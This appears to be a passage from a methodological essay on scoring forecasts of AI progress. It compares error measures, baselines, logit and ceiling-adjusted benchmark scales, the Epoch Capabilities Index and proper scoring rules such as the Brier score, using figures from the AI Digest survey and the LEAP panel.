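Gneiting also shows with a simulation how badly a mismatch can mislead. Three imaginary forecasters predicted a volatile asset's value 100,000 times. A statistician who knew how the data arose always gave the true mean, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, but the pessimist narrowly won on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and won on percentage error by a factor of about 18. When Gneiting divided the errors by the forecast instead of the outcome, the optimist won. The statistician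 lost on these measures because the mean does not minimize them. A forecaster with the same knowledge who gave the median would have had the lowest absolute error, 0.86. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns that the same kind of mismatch can rank skilful forecasts below an uninformed no-change forecast.

Gneiting recommends announcing the error measure in advance, or asking for a specific number, such as the median, and then using a measure that rewards it. The gap between the median and the mean is large for AI revenue. Cotra's forecast for December 2026 had a median of $110 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. If $40, $85, $205 and $400 billion are typical values for the four ranges that Cotra's three figures define, the mean is about $175 billion. Someone with Cotra's beliefs should therefore answer $110 billion if scored by absolute error and about $175 billion if scored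 by squared error.

The AI Digest survey's organisers treated each answer as the respondent's median, so absolute error and the unsigned log ratio fit their data, but percentage error does not. Survey writers can make clear that they want a median by asking for "the value that you think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below".

### Scores on the seven survey questions

The next table scores the survey's median forecasts with each measure. The last column divides each error by the error of a no-change forecast based on the starting values in the report's earlier table.

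| Question | Absolute error | Percentage error | Symmetric percentage error | Log ratio | Error ÷ no-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.03 | 2.7% | 2.7% | −0.03 | 0.057 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.1 points | 8.8% | 8.4% | +0.08 | 0.274 |
| Cybench | 20 points | 24.4% | 27.8% | −0.28 | 0.426 |
| OSWorld | 12.6 points | 17.4% | 19.0% | −0.19 | 0.262 |
| FrontierMath | 0.7 points | 1.7% | 1.7% | −0.02 | 0.018 |
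| AI company revenue | $14.4 billion | 47.4% | 62.1% | −0.64 | 0.560 |
| Public concern | 1.375 points | 220% | 104.8% | +1.16 | 7.857 |
| Average, ignoring signs | none | 46.0% | 32.3% | 0.34 | 1.35 |

The public concern question accounts for 68% of the summed percentage error. Without it, the average percentage error falls from 46% to 17%. Public concern's share drops to 46% with the symmetric version and 48% with the log ratio. An average log ratio of 0.34 means the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.4.

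Averaging the signed errors has a different problem, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel. The seven signed log ratios average +0.01, so the forecasts seem to have had almost no bias, but only because one large overestimate, on public concern, cancels five underestimates. The other six questions average −0.18, so those forecasts were about 16% too low on average. Whether AI progress surprised people depends on whether the average should include a poll about public opinion, which can't be decided with an error formula.

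The choice of measure also changes which forecaster looks better. Suppose Cara and Dan both copy the median forecasts with one change each. Cara forecasts 1% for public concern instead of 2%, and Dan forecasts $25 billion for revenue instead of $16 billion. Both changes are improvements.

| Measure | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute errors, benchmarks as fractions | 14.84 | 5.85 |
| Average percentage error | 23% | 42% |
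| Average log ratio, ignoring signs | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Dan wins easily on absolute error because revenue makes up almost all of the score, while Cara wins easily on percentage error because public concern makes up most of that score. The log ratio puts them close together, with Cara slightly ahead, which seems the most sensible result. Cara halved an error of a factor of 3.2, while Dan reduced an error of a factor of 1.9 to about 1.2.

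### Dividing by the no-change error

Dividing a forecast's error by the baseline's error is a way to allow for how much each quantity moved, but averaging the resulting ratios can be misleading. The median forecast beat the no-change forecast on six of the seven questions, usually by a wide margin. Yet the seven ratios average 1.35, which would suggest that predicting no change was better overall.

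Public concern alone causes this, because its ratio of 7.857 makes up 83% of the sum. The poll figure rose from 0.45% to 0.625%, so the no-change forecast missed by only 0.175 points, or fewer than two people in a thousand. The median forecast was poor, but its miss of 1.375 points was still small in absolute terms.

The poll can't measure anything as small as 0.175 points, because Gallup prints whole percentages and uses an asterisk for a share below half a percent. In Gallup (2025), the technology row has a dash for September 2024 and an asterisk for every month from October 2024 to March 2025. Gallup (2026) has an asterisk for November 2025 and 1% for December. The survey's figures look like averages of such entries. A dash counted as zero and three asterisks counted as 0.5% average 0.375%, which rounds to 0.38%, the alternative starting value that Epoch AI gives for September to December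 2024. Three asterisks and one entry of 1% average exactly 0.625%. If the organisers worked this way, they counted each asterisk at the top of its possible range.

Small changes to these figures therefore have large effects. Using a starting value of 0.38% instead of 0.45% raises the no-change error from 0.175 to 0.245 points and lowers the average ratio from 1.35 to 1.03. At 0.37%, the forecasters and the baseline would be practically tied. Planned Obsolescence uses 1%, the reading for December 2025 alone, as the latest value. With that outcome, the average ratio would be 0.49, and the forecasters would seem to have halved the baseline's error. Other doubtful starting values matter much less. Raising the starting value for revenue from $4.7 billion to $6.4 billion changes that question's ratio only from 0.56 to 0.60, because revenue ended far from both figures.

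The same problem could recur at the end of 2026. Cotra's median forecast for the December 2026 poll is 2%, up from 1% a year earlier. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, the technology entry is either 1% or an asterisk for every month from March to September 2026. If December's entry is 1%, the no-change forecast will have zero error, and the ratio for every other forecast will be infinite.

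Hyndman and Koehler write that relative errors have an undefined mean and an infinite variance, so an average of such ratios may not settle as the scorer adds questions. Dividing by |S − A| also gives the most weight to outcomes near the starting value, so by Gneiting's rule about weights, the forecast with the best expected score moves towards no change. In the extreme case, a forecaster believes that the outcome could fall anywhere in a continuous range around the starting value. Any forecast other than the starting value then has an infinite expected ratio, while the starting value always scores exactly 1, so someone who understood the formula would forecast no change on every such question.

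### Arithmetic and geometric averages

The *arithmetic mean* adds the ratios and divides by their number. The *geometric mean* multiplies them and takes the root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting back:

geometric mean = exp((ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln rₙ) / n)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the ratios for the n questions. The logarithms of the seven survey ratios average −1.27, so the geometric mean is 0.28. On this measure, the median forecasts' errors were typically a little over a quarter of the no-change errors.

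Davydenko and Fildes explain why the arithmetic mean is misleading for error ratios. Suppose a forecaster's error is half the baseline's on one question and double the baseline's on another. The two results should cancel out, but the ratios 0.5 and 2 average 1.25, so the forecaster looks worse than the baseline. This happens because a ratio can rise above 1 without limit but can't fall below 0. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, so the two results cancel out.

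An arithmetic mean of ratios also depends on which forecast's error is the denominator. If the scorer divides the no-change errors by the median forecasters' errors instead, the seven ratios average 12.1, which makes no change look 12 times as bad as the forecasters. Each side therefore looks worse than the other when its errors are the numerator. The geometric mean of the reversed ratios is 3.56, which is 1/0.28 allowing for rounding, so the conclusion is the same whichever way the scorer divides.

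When two people are compared by their geometric means, the baseline's error also cancels out because it appears in both scores. Gallup's asterisks therefore don't affect the comparison between Cara and Dan. Cara's arithmetic mean is 0.53 and Dan's is 1.30, mostly because of a denominator that neither of them influenced. Their geometric means are 0.23 and 0.24.

Harsher starting values don't reverse the geometric mean's result for the group either. A set with each value closer to the outcome is 0.61 for RE-Bench, 62% for SWE-bench Verified, 45% for Cybench, 24% for FrontierMath and $6.4 billion for revenue. The geometric mean then rises only from 0.28 to 0.35, and the arithmetic mean from 1.35 to 1.39, which is still worse than no change.

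But the geometric mean is too sensitive to very small errors. The median FrontierMath forecast was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%, a ratio of 0.018. Without that question, the geometric mean would be 0.44 instead of 0.28. If the forecast had been 40.6%, the geometric mean would have dropped to 0.21, and if it had been 40.7%, the geometric mean would have been zero, however bad the other six forecasts were. Cutting the FrontierMath error from 0.7 points to 0.1 improves the score as much as cutting the Cybench error from 20 points to just under 3. Yet 0.7 points on a test of 300 problems is about two problems, and published o3 scores on FrontierMath differed by more than five points depending on who ran the test.

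Davydenko and Fildes identify a related weakness by comparing two methods with the same mean squared error. One has normally distributed errors, and the other has many tiny errors and a few enormous ones. The geometric mean of the relative errors is 0.69 in favour of the second method. A forecaster who knew that a few questions would be scored with a geometric mean would have a reason to forecast the value most likely to be exactly right instead of the median.

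Their solution needs several forecasts on each question. For each question, the scorer averages a forecaster's absolute errors over several dates and divides by the baseline's average over the same dates. The scorer then takes the geometric mean of these ratios across questions. Because the errors are averaged first, one lucky forecast can't bring a question's average near zero. Davydenko and Fildes say that the remaining distortion is usually negligible when a question has more than five outcomes. The AI Digest survey had one outcome per question, so their method would give the ordinary geometric mean of 0.28. An organiser who asked for forecasts of the same benchmarks every quarter could use the method properly after a year and a half.

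In Davydenko and Fildes's own data, the choice of error measure can reverse a practical conclusion. They studied 6,882 computer-generated monthly sales forecasts for 412 products, which company experts had adjusted by hand. The adjustments raised the average percentage error from 48% to 57% but lowered the median percentage error from 25% to 20%. By the method that averages within each product first, the adjustments improved the forecasts by 10%. Davydenko and Fildes attribute the increase in average percentage error to a few extreme percentages.

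### Medians, trimming and caps

A scorer can limit the damage from extreme ratios in several ways, each of which throws away some information.

The median of the seven ratios is 0.27, the value for SWE-bench Verified. It doesn't change if public concern starts at 0.38% or 0.45%, or if the FrontierMath forecast is exactly right. But it also doesn't change when important forecasts get much worse. If the median respondent had expected the three AI companies to earn nothing, the revenue ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.56, and the median ratio would still have been 0.27. Davydenko and Fildes make the same criticism of median percentage errors, which they find insensitive to large errors even when those errors are not outliers.

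Counting the questions on which a forecaster beat the baseline is even more robust. The median forecast won six out of seven. But that count gives a narrow win the same weight as a near-perfect forecast, and a slight loss the same weight as the public concern result.

Trimming means dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging. Without FrontierMath and public concern, the arithmetic mean is 0.32 and the geometric mean is 0.25, much closer together than the untrimmed 1.35 and 0.28. But trimming hides the group's worst forecast, which reflects a real tendency to expect AI to matter more to the public than it did. Trimming also suits long lists better than short ones. Davydenko and Fildes suggest dropping the top and bottom 5%, which is less than one question at each end of a list of seven. They warn that trimming lopsided data such as raw ratios biases the average, and recommend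 trimming the logarithms instead.

Capping keeps every question but replaces extreme values with a limit. Armstrong and Collopy raise any ratio below 0.01 to 0.01 and lower any ratio above 10 to 10. All seven survey ratios lie within those limits, so this capping would not change them. Tighter limits do change the result, which then depends on the limit the scorer chooses. A cap of 2 gives an arithmetic mean of 0.51, and a cap of 1 gives 0.37. A floor of 0.1 raises the geometric mean from 0.28 to 0.39.

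Averaging ranks is another option, and it can change the winner. *Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok et al., 2025) tested AI models on 71 forecasting tasks that required combining numbers with written information. Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest average error score, 0.159 against 0.274 for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had a slightly better average rank, 4.38 against 4.52, though the difference was within the margin of error. GPT-4o did much worse on the tasks that relied on causal information, and a very bad score ranks only a few places below an ordinary one.

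Armstrong and Collopy tested how consistently different error measures rank forecasting methods. They split annual and quarterly data series into groups of about 20, used each measure to rank 11 to 13 methods within each group, and calculated the correlation between the groups' rankings, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Measure | Average correlation between groups |
|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.20 |
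| Median percentage error | 0.40 |
| Average percentage error | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean of relative errors | 0.53 |
| Median of relative errors | 0.58 |
| Share of series on which the method beat no change | 0.70 |

The measures that compare a method with a baseline gave the most repeatable rankings. Armstrong and Collopy calculated that the root mean squared error would need 170 series to be as reliable as the share of wins is with 18. The average correlation between rankings by different measures rose from 0.34 with 18 annual series to 0.68 with 90. The choice of measure therefore matters most in small samples, and a survey with seven questions is smaller than any sample they tested. To pick the most accurate method, they recommend the median relative error when there are few series and the median percentage error when there are many.

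These rankings cover only statistical methods on economic data. Repeatable rankings can also be wrong, and Armstrong and Collopy note that the share of wins agreed poorly with the consensus of the other measures, probably because it ignores the size of the errors.

A limit based on measurement precision is less arbitrary than a fixed cap. Gallup's entries can't separate values less than about half a point apart, so the scorer could treat the no-change error on public concern as at least 0.5 points, which would lower the ratio from 7.857 to 2.75. On FrontierMath, a score near 40% on 300 problems has a standard error of about 2.8 points from the choice of problems, so the scorer could treat the forecast's miss as 2.8 points instead of 0.7, which would raise the ratio from 0.018 to 0.072.

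With those two adjustments, the arithmetic mean is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.29. Both now put the forecasters well ahead of a forecast of no change, though they still differ by a factor of two. RE-Bench probably needs a similar limit, since its outcome came from one model's results on five tasks, but nobody has published the uncertainty in that figure. Scorers who use such limits have to set them for each question in advance, like the rest of the scoring rule.

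## Choosing a scale for benchmarks with floors and ceilings

A benchmark score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so an error of ten percentage points means different things at different parts of the scale. A system that goes from 5% to 15% solves three times as many tasks, while one that goes from 50% to 60% solves a fifth more. A system that goes from 90% to 100% solves only a ninth more, but it no longer fails any task in the test. Absolute error in percentage points gives all these gains equal weight.

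The spread of question difficulty also affects how much improvement a score gain represents. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a benchmark with 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the score reacts strongly to small improvements near that level of difficulty and hardly at all to improvements elsewhere. If their difficulty varies widely, the score responds over a much wider range of ability, but it is noisier because only a few questions test each level. A ten-point gain can therefore reflect a larger improvement on a benchmark with varied difficulty than on one whose questions are about equally hard.

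### Points, logarithms and logits

The usual alternatives to percentage points are the logarithm of the score, which compares forecasts by their ratio, and the logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of a score is the logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the score as a proportion. The odds are the number of tasks solved for each task failed, so a score of 90% has odds of 9. The logit is zero at 50%, falls without limit as the score approaches 0%, and rises without limit as it approaches 100%.

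The table measures three doublings of a score on each scale.

| Rise in score | Points | Logarithm | Logits | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 2.04 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 2.25 |
| 45% to 90% | 45 | 0.69 | 2.40 | 11 |

The three rises are equal on the logarithmic scale because each is a doubling, and Todd makes this point by comparing the first two. Logits give nearly the same result for low scores, because a system that used to fail 98% of tasks and now fails 96% has hardly changed its failure rate. But the rise from 45% to 90% cuts the failure rate from 55% to 10%, which the logit reflects and the logarithm of the score does not. A steady trend on the logarithmic scale also cannot continue from there, since another doubling would give 180%.

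The choice of scale can change which of two real forecast misses looks worse. The next table covers the four benchmarks in the AI Digest survey that are scored in percent. A logit miss is the sum of two log ratios, one for the tasks solved and one for the tasks failed, so the table gives both. The rounded values may not add up exactly.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Miss in points | Log ratio, tasks solved | Log ratio, tasks failed | Miss in logits |
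|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 20.0 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In percentage points, the OSWorld miss is almost 1.8 times the SWE-bench Verified miss. As a ratio of failure rates, the SWE-bench Verified miss is slightly larger. The median respondent expected AI to fail 12% of the SWE-bench Verified problems and it failed 19.1%, which is 1.6 times as many. On OSWorld, the expected failure rate was 1.5 times the actual one. In logits, the two misses are nearly equal. Neither ordering is a mistake, because the failure rate matters most to someone who wants to leave an AI system unsupervised, and the success rate matters most to someone who wants to know how many tasks AI can now do.

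Logits also change the comparison with a no-change forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 88%, the no-change forecast was 55%, and the actual score was 80.9%. The median forecast's error was 27% of the no-change error in percentage points but 44% in logits, because each point between 80.9% and 88% is a larger difference in logits than a point between 55% and 80.9%.

On a single question, the scale often doesn't affect how forecasts rank. If two forecasts are both too low, the lower one is worse in points, logarithms, logits or any other scale that keeps scores in the same order. The ranking can change only when the forecasts are on opposite sides of the outcome. Suppose the best score is 90%, and the forecasts were 82% and 97%. The 97% forecast is closer in points, with a miss of 7 against 8, but the 82% forecast is closer in logits, with a miss of 0.68 against 1.28. When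 a scorer adds up several questions, the scale also determines how much each one counts. The same is true of CRPS, which scores whole distributions.

With absolute logit error, as with the unsigned log ratio, forecasters should still report their median.

### FrontierMath forecasts on the LEAP panel

The scales differ most when an outcome lands near the ceiling, as happened with FrontierMath. Todd's August 2025 forecast of 32%, made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best score still passed 32% a year early and reached 94% in September.

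The 62-point miss on FrontierMath is 3.5 logits. Todd expected AI to solve about one problem for every two it failed, but it solved nearly 16 for every one it failed, so the forecast odds were too low by a factor of 33. Todd also forecast that AI would reach 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. That miss is at least 30 points, or 1.3 logits. The FrontierMath miss is about twice as large in points and 2.6 times as large in logits.

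The FrontierMath miss has almost reached its limit in points but can still grow a good deal in logits. If the best score is 98% when the question resolves, the miss will grow from 62 points to 66, but from 3.5 logits to 4.6. The logit changes faster near the ends of the scale, so on a test of 300 problems, solving one more adds 0.013 logits at 50%, 0.06 at 94% and 0.19 at 98%. Scoring in logits near the ceiling therefore gives great weight to a few problems, whose results can depend on luck or a faulty question.

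Todd also forecast 97% for 2030. Measured in points, this forecast will probably look excellent, since the score is already 94%. But AI reached that level more than three years early, and this error shows only when the scorer converts it into time.

The scale also affects how much progress in mathematics seems to have sped up. The best score in Epoch AI's runs rose 22 points over 2025, from about 18.7% to 40.7%, and another 53 points by September 2026, to 94%. The second gain was 2.4 times the first in percentage points and 2.9 times in logits, but only 8% larger in logarithms.

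### Ceilings below 100% and floors above 0%

Some benchmarks contain faulty questions, which can make 100% unreachable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* cites analyses suggesting that between 5% and 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified have errors. If no system can solve those problems, the true ceiling is between 90% and 95%. Scorers can build a ceiling c and a floor g into the logit:

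adjusted logit(p) = ln((p − g) / (c − p))

With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, this is the ordinary logit. The table shows the median forecast of 88% and the outcome of 80.9% under different ceilings.

| Ceiling | Miss in logits | Miss ÷ no-change miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 1.60 | 0.92 |
| 89% | 2.18 | 1.20 |
| 87% | undefined | undefined |

If the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified is 90%, the forecast of 88% means AI would solve nearly every solvable problem, and AI fell well short of that. With that ceiling, the forecast ranks worst of the four, behind Cybench, instead of second best, and it barely beats a forecast of no change. With a ceiling of 89%, it does worse than a forecast of no change.

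The 87% in the last row comes from Epoch AI, which had run many models on the benchmark and found that, between them, they had solved 87% of the problems at least once. This is a poor choice of ceiling because better models may solve others. It would also leave the median respondent, who forecast 88%, and everyone who forecast more without a score, because the formula would require the logarithm of a negative number for any forecast above the ceiling.

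Akhtar and colleagues avoid the question by using the highest score that any model has reached as the ceiling. This works for detecting saturation but not for scoring forecasts, because the outcome of most forecasting questions is itself the highest score reached. The outcome's logit would then be infinite, as would every forecaster's error.

Faulty questions don't set a firm limit on scores either. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed SWE-bench Verified tasks have tests that reject working solutions, and that scores increasingly reflect whether a model saw the relevant code in training. A model that has seen the accepted solution may pass even a faulty test. For such a benchmark, a scorer could announce a ceiling to forecasters in advance and also report results on the ordinary logit scale. If the results depend heavily on the ceiling, as they do here,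 scoring in percentage points is safer.

Floors above zero cause a similar problem at the low end of the scale. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a system that guesses at random scores about 25%. A rise from 30% to 40% is only 0.44 ordinary logits, but it triples the margin over guessing, from 5 points to 15. If the formula includes the 25% floor, the same rise is 1.25 logits.

The best remedy is to ask about benchmarks whose scores still have room to rise, but it is hard to know in advance which those are. Among the benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 43% of those released in the previous two years were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the difference was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, which makes sense because a larger test can detect smaller differences between models.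 Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

Their saturation index is more useful for choosing questions than as a cut-off for discarding them. When they changed how strongly the formula depends on test size, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but more than three-quarters moved to a different category, such as from "high" to "moderate".

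### Scores of exactly 0% or 100%

The logit is infinite at 0% and 100%, so scorers who use it usually *clip* scores, replacing anything beyond a limit with the limit itself. Epoch AI, for example, clips scores to between 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting its capabilities index.

The clipping limit is arbitrary, and it can decide who wins. Suppose the outcome is 95%, Eva forecast 100% and Finn forecast 70%. Eva was off by 5 points and Finn by 25. If the scorer clips forecasts at 99%, Eva's error is 1.65 logits and Finn's is 2.10, so Eva wins. If the scorer clips at 99.9%, Eva's error rises to 3.96 logits and Finn wins. The winner changes at a limit of about 99.4%.

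A less arbitrary limit, though still a convention, is half a task, so that 100% counts as failing half of one task. The limit would be 98.75% for Cybench's 40 tasks and 99.9% for SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems. Eva would beat Finn on Cybench and lose on SWE-bench Verified. That is reasonable, since forecasting that AI will solve all of 500 problems is much bolder than forecasting that it will solve all of 40.

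Scoring in percentage points requires no clipping. It also keeps any one forecast from dominating the total, because no miss can exceed 100 points. For questions where many people are likely to answer 0% or 100%, these advantages may matter more than the logit's finer distinctions.

### One ability scale for many benchmarks

Even when two misses are equal in logits, they may reflect different misjudgements of AI progress, because scores rise faster on some benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, try to solve this by placing AI models and benchmarks on a single scale. Their approach resembles item response theory, which was developed for educational testing and can compare students who sat different exams. Each AI model m has one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark b has one number for its difficulty, D, and another for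 its slope, α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a proportion. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point.

The sigmoid is the reverse of the logit, so taking the logit of both sides gives logit(score) = α × (C − D). This leads to a simple way of scoring a forecast on the common scale. If F is the forecast and A the outcome, the difficulty cancels out:

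miss in capability = (logit(F) − logit(A)) / α

Dividing by the slope can greatly change the measured size of a forecast error. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its regularly updated version of the scale. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A forecast of 20% when the outcome was 80% misses by 60 percentage points, or 2.8 logits, on either benchmark. On the index, the miss is about 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI, because scores on WeirdML rise more slowly with progress.

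Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. The data can't determine the scale's units or zero point. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty gives the same predicted scores, and so does adding the same number to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports a 90% range for each of the other models.

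The model did well in several tests. It explained 71% of the variation in scores, on average, on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues also used about 60% of the AI models in METR's data to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and this relationship explained 85% of the variation among the rest. When they used a single benchmark instead of capability, the median was 62%. When they dropped benchmarks at random and repeated the analysis 100 times, the estimated rate of progress was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases.

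As a check, they replaced the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. If the straight line is right, equal steps in points are equal steps in capability on any one benchmark, and logits exaggerate misses near 0% and 100%. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variation and the sigmoid 86.4%, and the two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well. The benchmark data therefore offer little reason to prefer logits to points.

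The scale is also useful for making forecasts. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A forecaster can extend that trend to a future date and use the equation to convert the projected capability into a score on any benchmark with a known difficulty and slope. For example, if the best model rises from 150 to 160 on Epoch AI's index, its expected score rises from 59% to 76% on WeirdML and from 72% to 96% on ARC-AGI. A scorer could use these projected scores as a "trend continues" baseline, which slows down near the ceiling, unlike a straight line in points.

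To test the method, Ho and colleagues extended the trend from September 2024 and compared the forecast with the following year's results. They chose that date, just before reasoning models appeared, to make the test as hard as possible. The forecast was slightly too low, probably because of these models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Ajeya Cotra used the index in this way for the January 2026 forecasts on Planned Obsolescence. Its top score was then 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year. Cotra estimated that an index score of 169 would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath, but forecast a slightly lower score, perhaps 80%, because progress would probably slow near saturation. The score in September was 94%, so the forecast of 80% was 14 points (1.4 logits) too low, and 85% would have been 9 points (1.0 logits) too low. The sigmoid already flattens near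 the top, so lowering the forecast partly counted the same slowdown twice. Both figures were much closer than Todd's 32%, but Cotra had five more months of evidence.

One of the method's strong assumptions is that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the index to four kinds of skill, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, which a single scale of difficulty can't represent. If a forecast for a coding benchmark is wrong because a company concentrated on coding, converting the error to general capability misrepresents what the forecaster got wrong.

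Ho and colleagues think the estimates also overstate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where nearly every model scores close to zero and the curve is almost flat. Forecasting questions are often about these benchmarks. And the method treats each benchmark as one result, whatever its size, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

Forecasts of the index itself have a further problem. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's value can shift as new results arrive, even if nobody has retested that model, because Epoch AI fits all the numbers together. The two anchor models may also change. As with METR's time horizons, a question about the index needs to specify the date of the reading, and it should also specify the anchors.

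### Do benchmark scores have a natural unit?

Some critics think that no scale can turn benchmark scores into amounts of progress. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that most benchmarks are collections of tasks chosen and weighted without a principled rule. Their scores can show that one model is probably better than another, but not by how much. For example, a sudden gain of 20 points on FrontierMath means 60 more problems solved, which might reflect a general improvement in mathematics or one new skill that happened to apply to 60 similar problems.

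Epoch AI's account of the 2025 survey includes a forecasting mistake of this kind. Its writer expected the best FrontierMath score to pass 50% by the end of 2025 and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so a system that could do graduate work might be expected to score about 75%. The actual score was 40.7%. The levels did not cleanly separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

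*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* extends the criticism to the capabilities index. Its central objection is that the S-shaped curve, not the data, determines the size of each step. Under the standard curve, going from 27% to 50% is one unit and from 27% to 88% is three, but only because the modeller chose that curve. The index also assumes that the curves for different benchmarks differ only in position and steepness. If each benchmark's curve can have its own shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

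Using the same slope for every benchmark would give the units a clearer meaning, because a given gain in capability would multiply the odds of success by the same amount on every question. But the units would still measure success at answering benchmark questions, which may not rise at the same rate as the ability people care about.

The two essays disagree about measures with real-world units. The first accepts METR's time horizon more readily because hours are a natural quantity. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that hours can mislead too. METR estimates 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

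In reply to the criticism, Epoch AI maintains that its scale is linear in the sense that a 10-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive at any level, though it accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. Readers of the Y-axis post offered more practical answers. One asked whether trends that have been straight on a chosen scale tend to stay straight, which would make the scale useful for prediction whatever its units mean. Another proposed treating benchmarks as contests between pairs of models and calculating ratings from the wins, as in chess. The ratings would show the chance that one model beats another, but they would ignore the size of each win. A third suggested reporting what share of people a model outperforms, which is the comparison many readers want.

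The critics also concede that the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, and that its upward trend would look much the same under other reasonable curves. Their stronger objection concerns changes in the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But the benchmarks released since 2024 are about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many test the kind of reasoning that new models are good at, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from the tests. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. A trend baseline that starts in 2024 may therefore be too steep or too shallow, and the benchmark data alone can't show which.

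A scorer can still grade a forecast of a single benchmark score. Todd predicted 32% and the score was 94%, and both numbers have an exact meaning. The criticism applies when the scorer adds misses from different benchmarks or claims that AI progressed a certain number of times faster than forecast, because the result depends on a choice of weights. A reasonable default is to commit in advance to scoring in logits, with a stated ceiling and scores kept at least half a task from either end, and to publish the results in percentage points as well. If a forecaster's rank differs between the two, the ranking depends on the scale, and readers should know that before they conclude that one person understood AI better than another.

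## Scoring probabilities and ranges

A single outcome can rarely show that a probability was wrong. For example, Ajeya Cotra's 10% chance of near-complete automation of AI research by the end of 2026 could be reasonable whether or not the event happens. A scorer can still compare such forecasts over many questions, as long as the scoring rule gives forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs.

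### What makes a scoring rule proper

A *scoring rule* turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report has a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier with proposing the earliest such rule in 1950 and John McCarthy with first stating the general condition clearly in 1956.

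The *Brier score* for a yes/no question is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)²

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of "yes", and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was 30% for the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The question resolved as "yes", so the forecast's Brier score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

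To check that the rule is proper, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. Raising or lowering the reported probability from that point therefore makes the expected score worse.

Absolute error on a probability, |p − y|, fails the same check. Its expected value is

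q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q)

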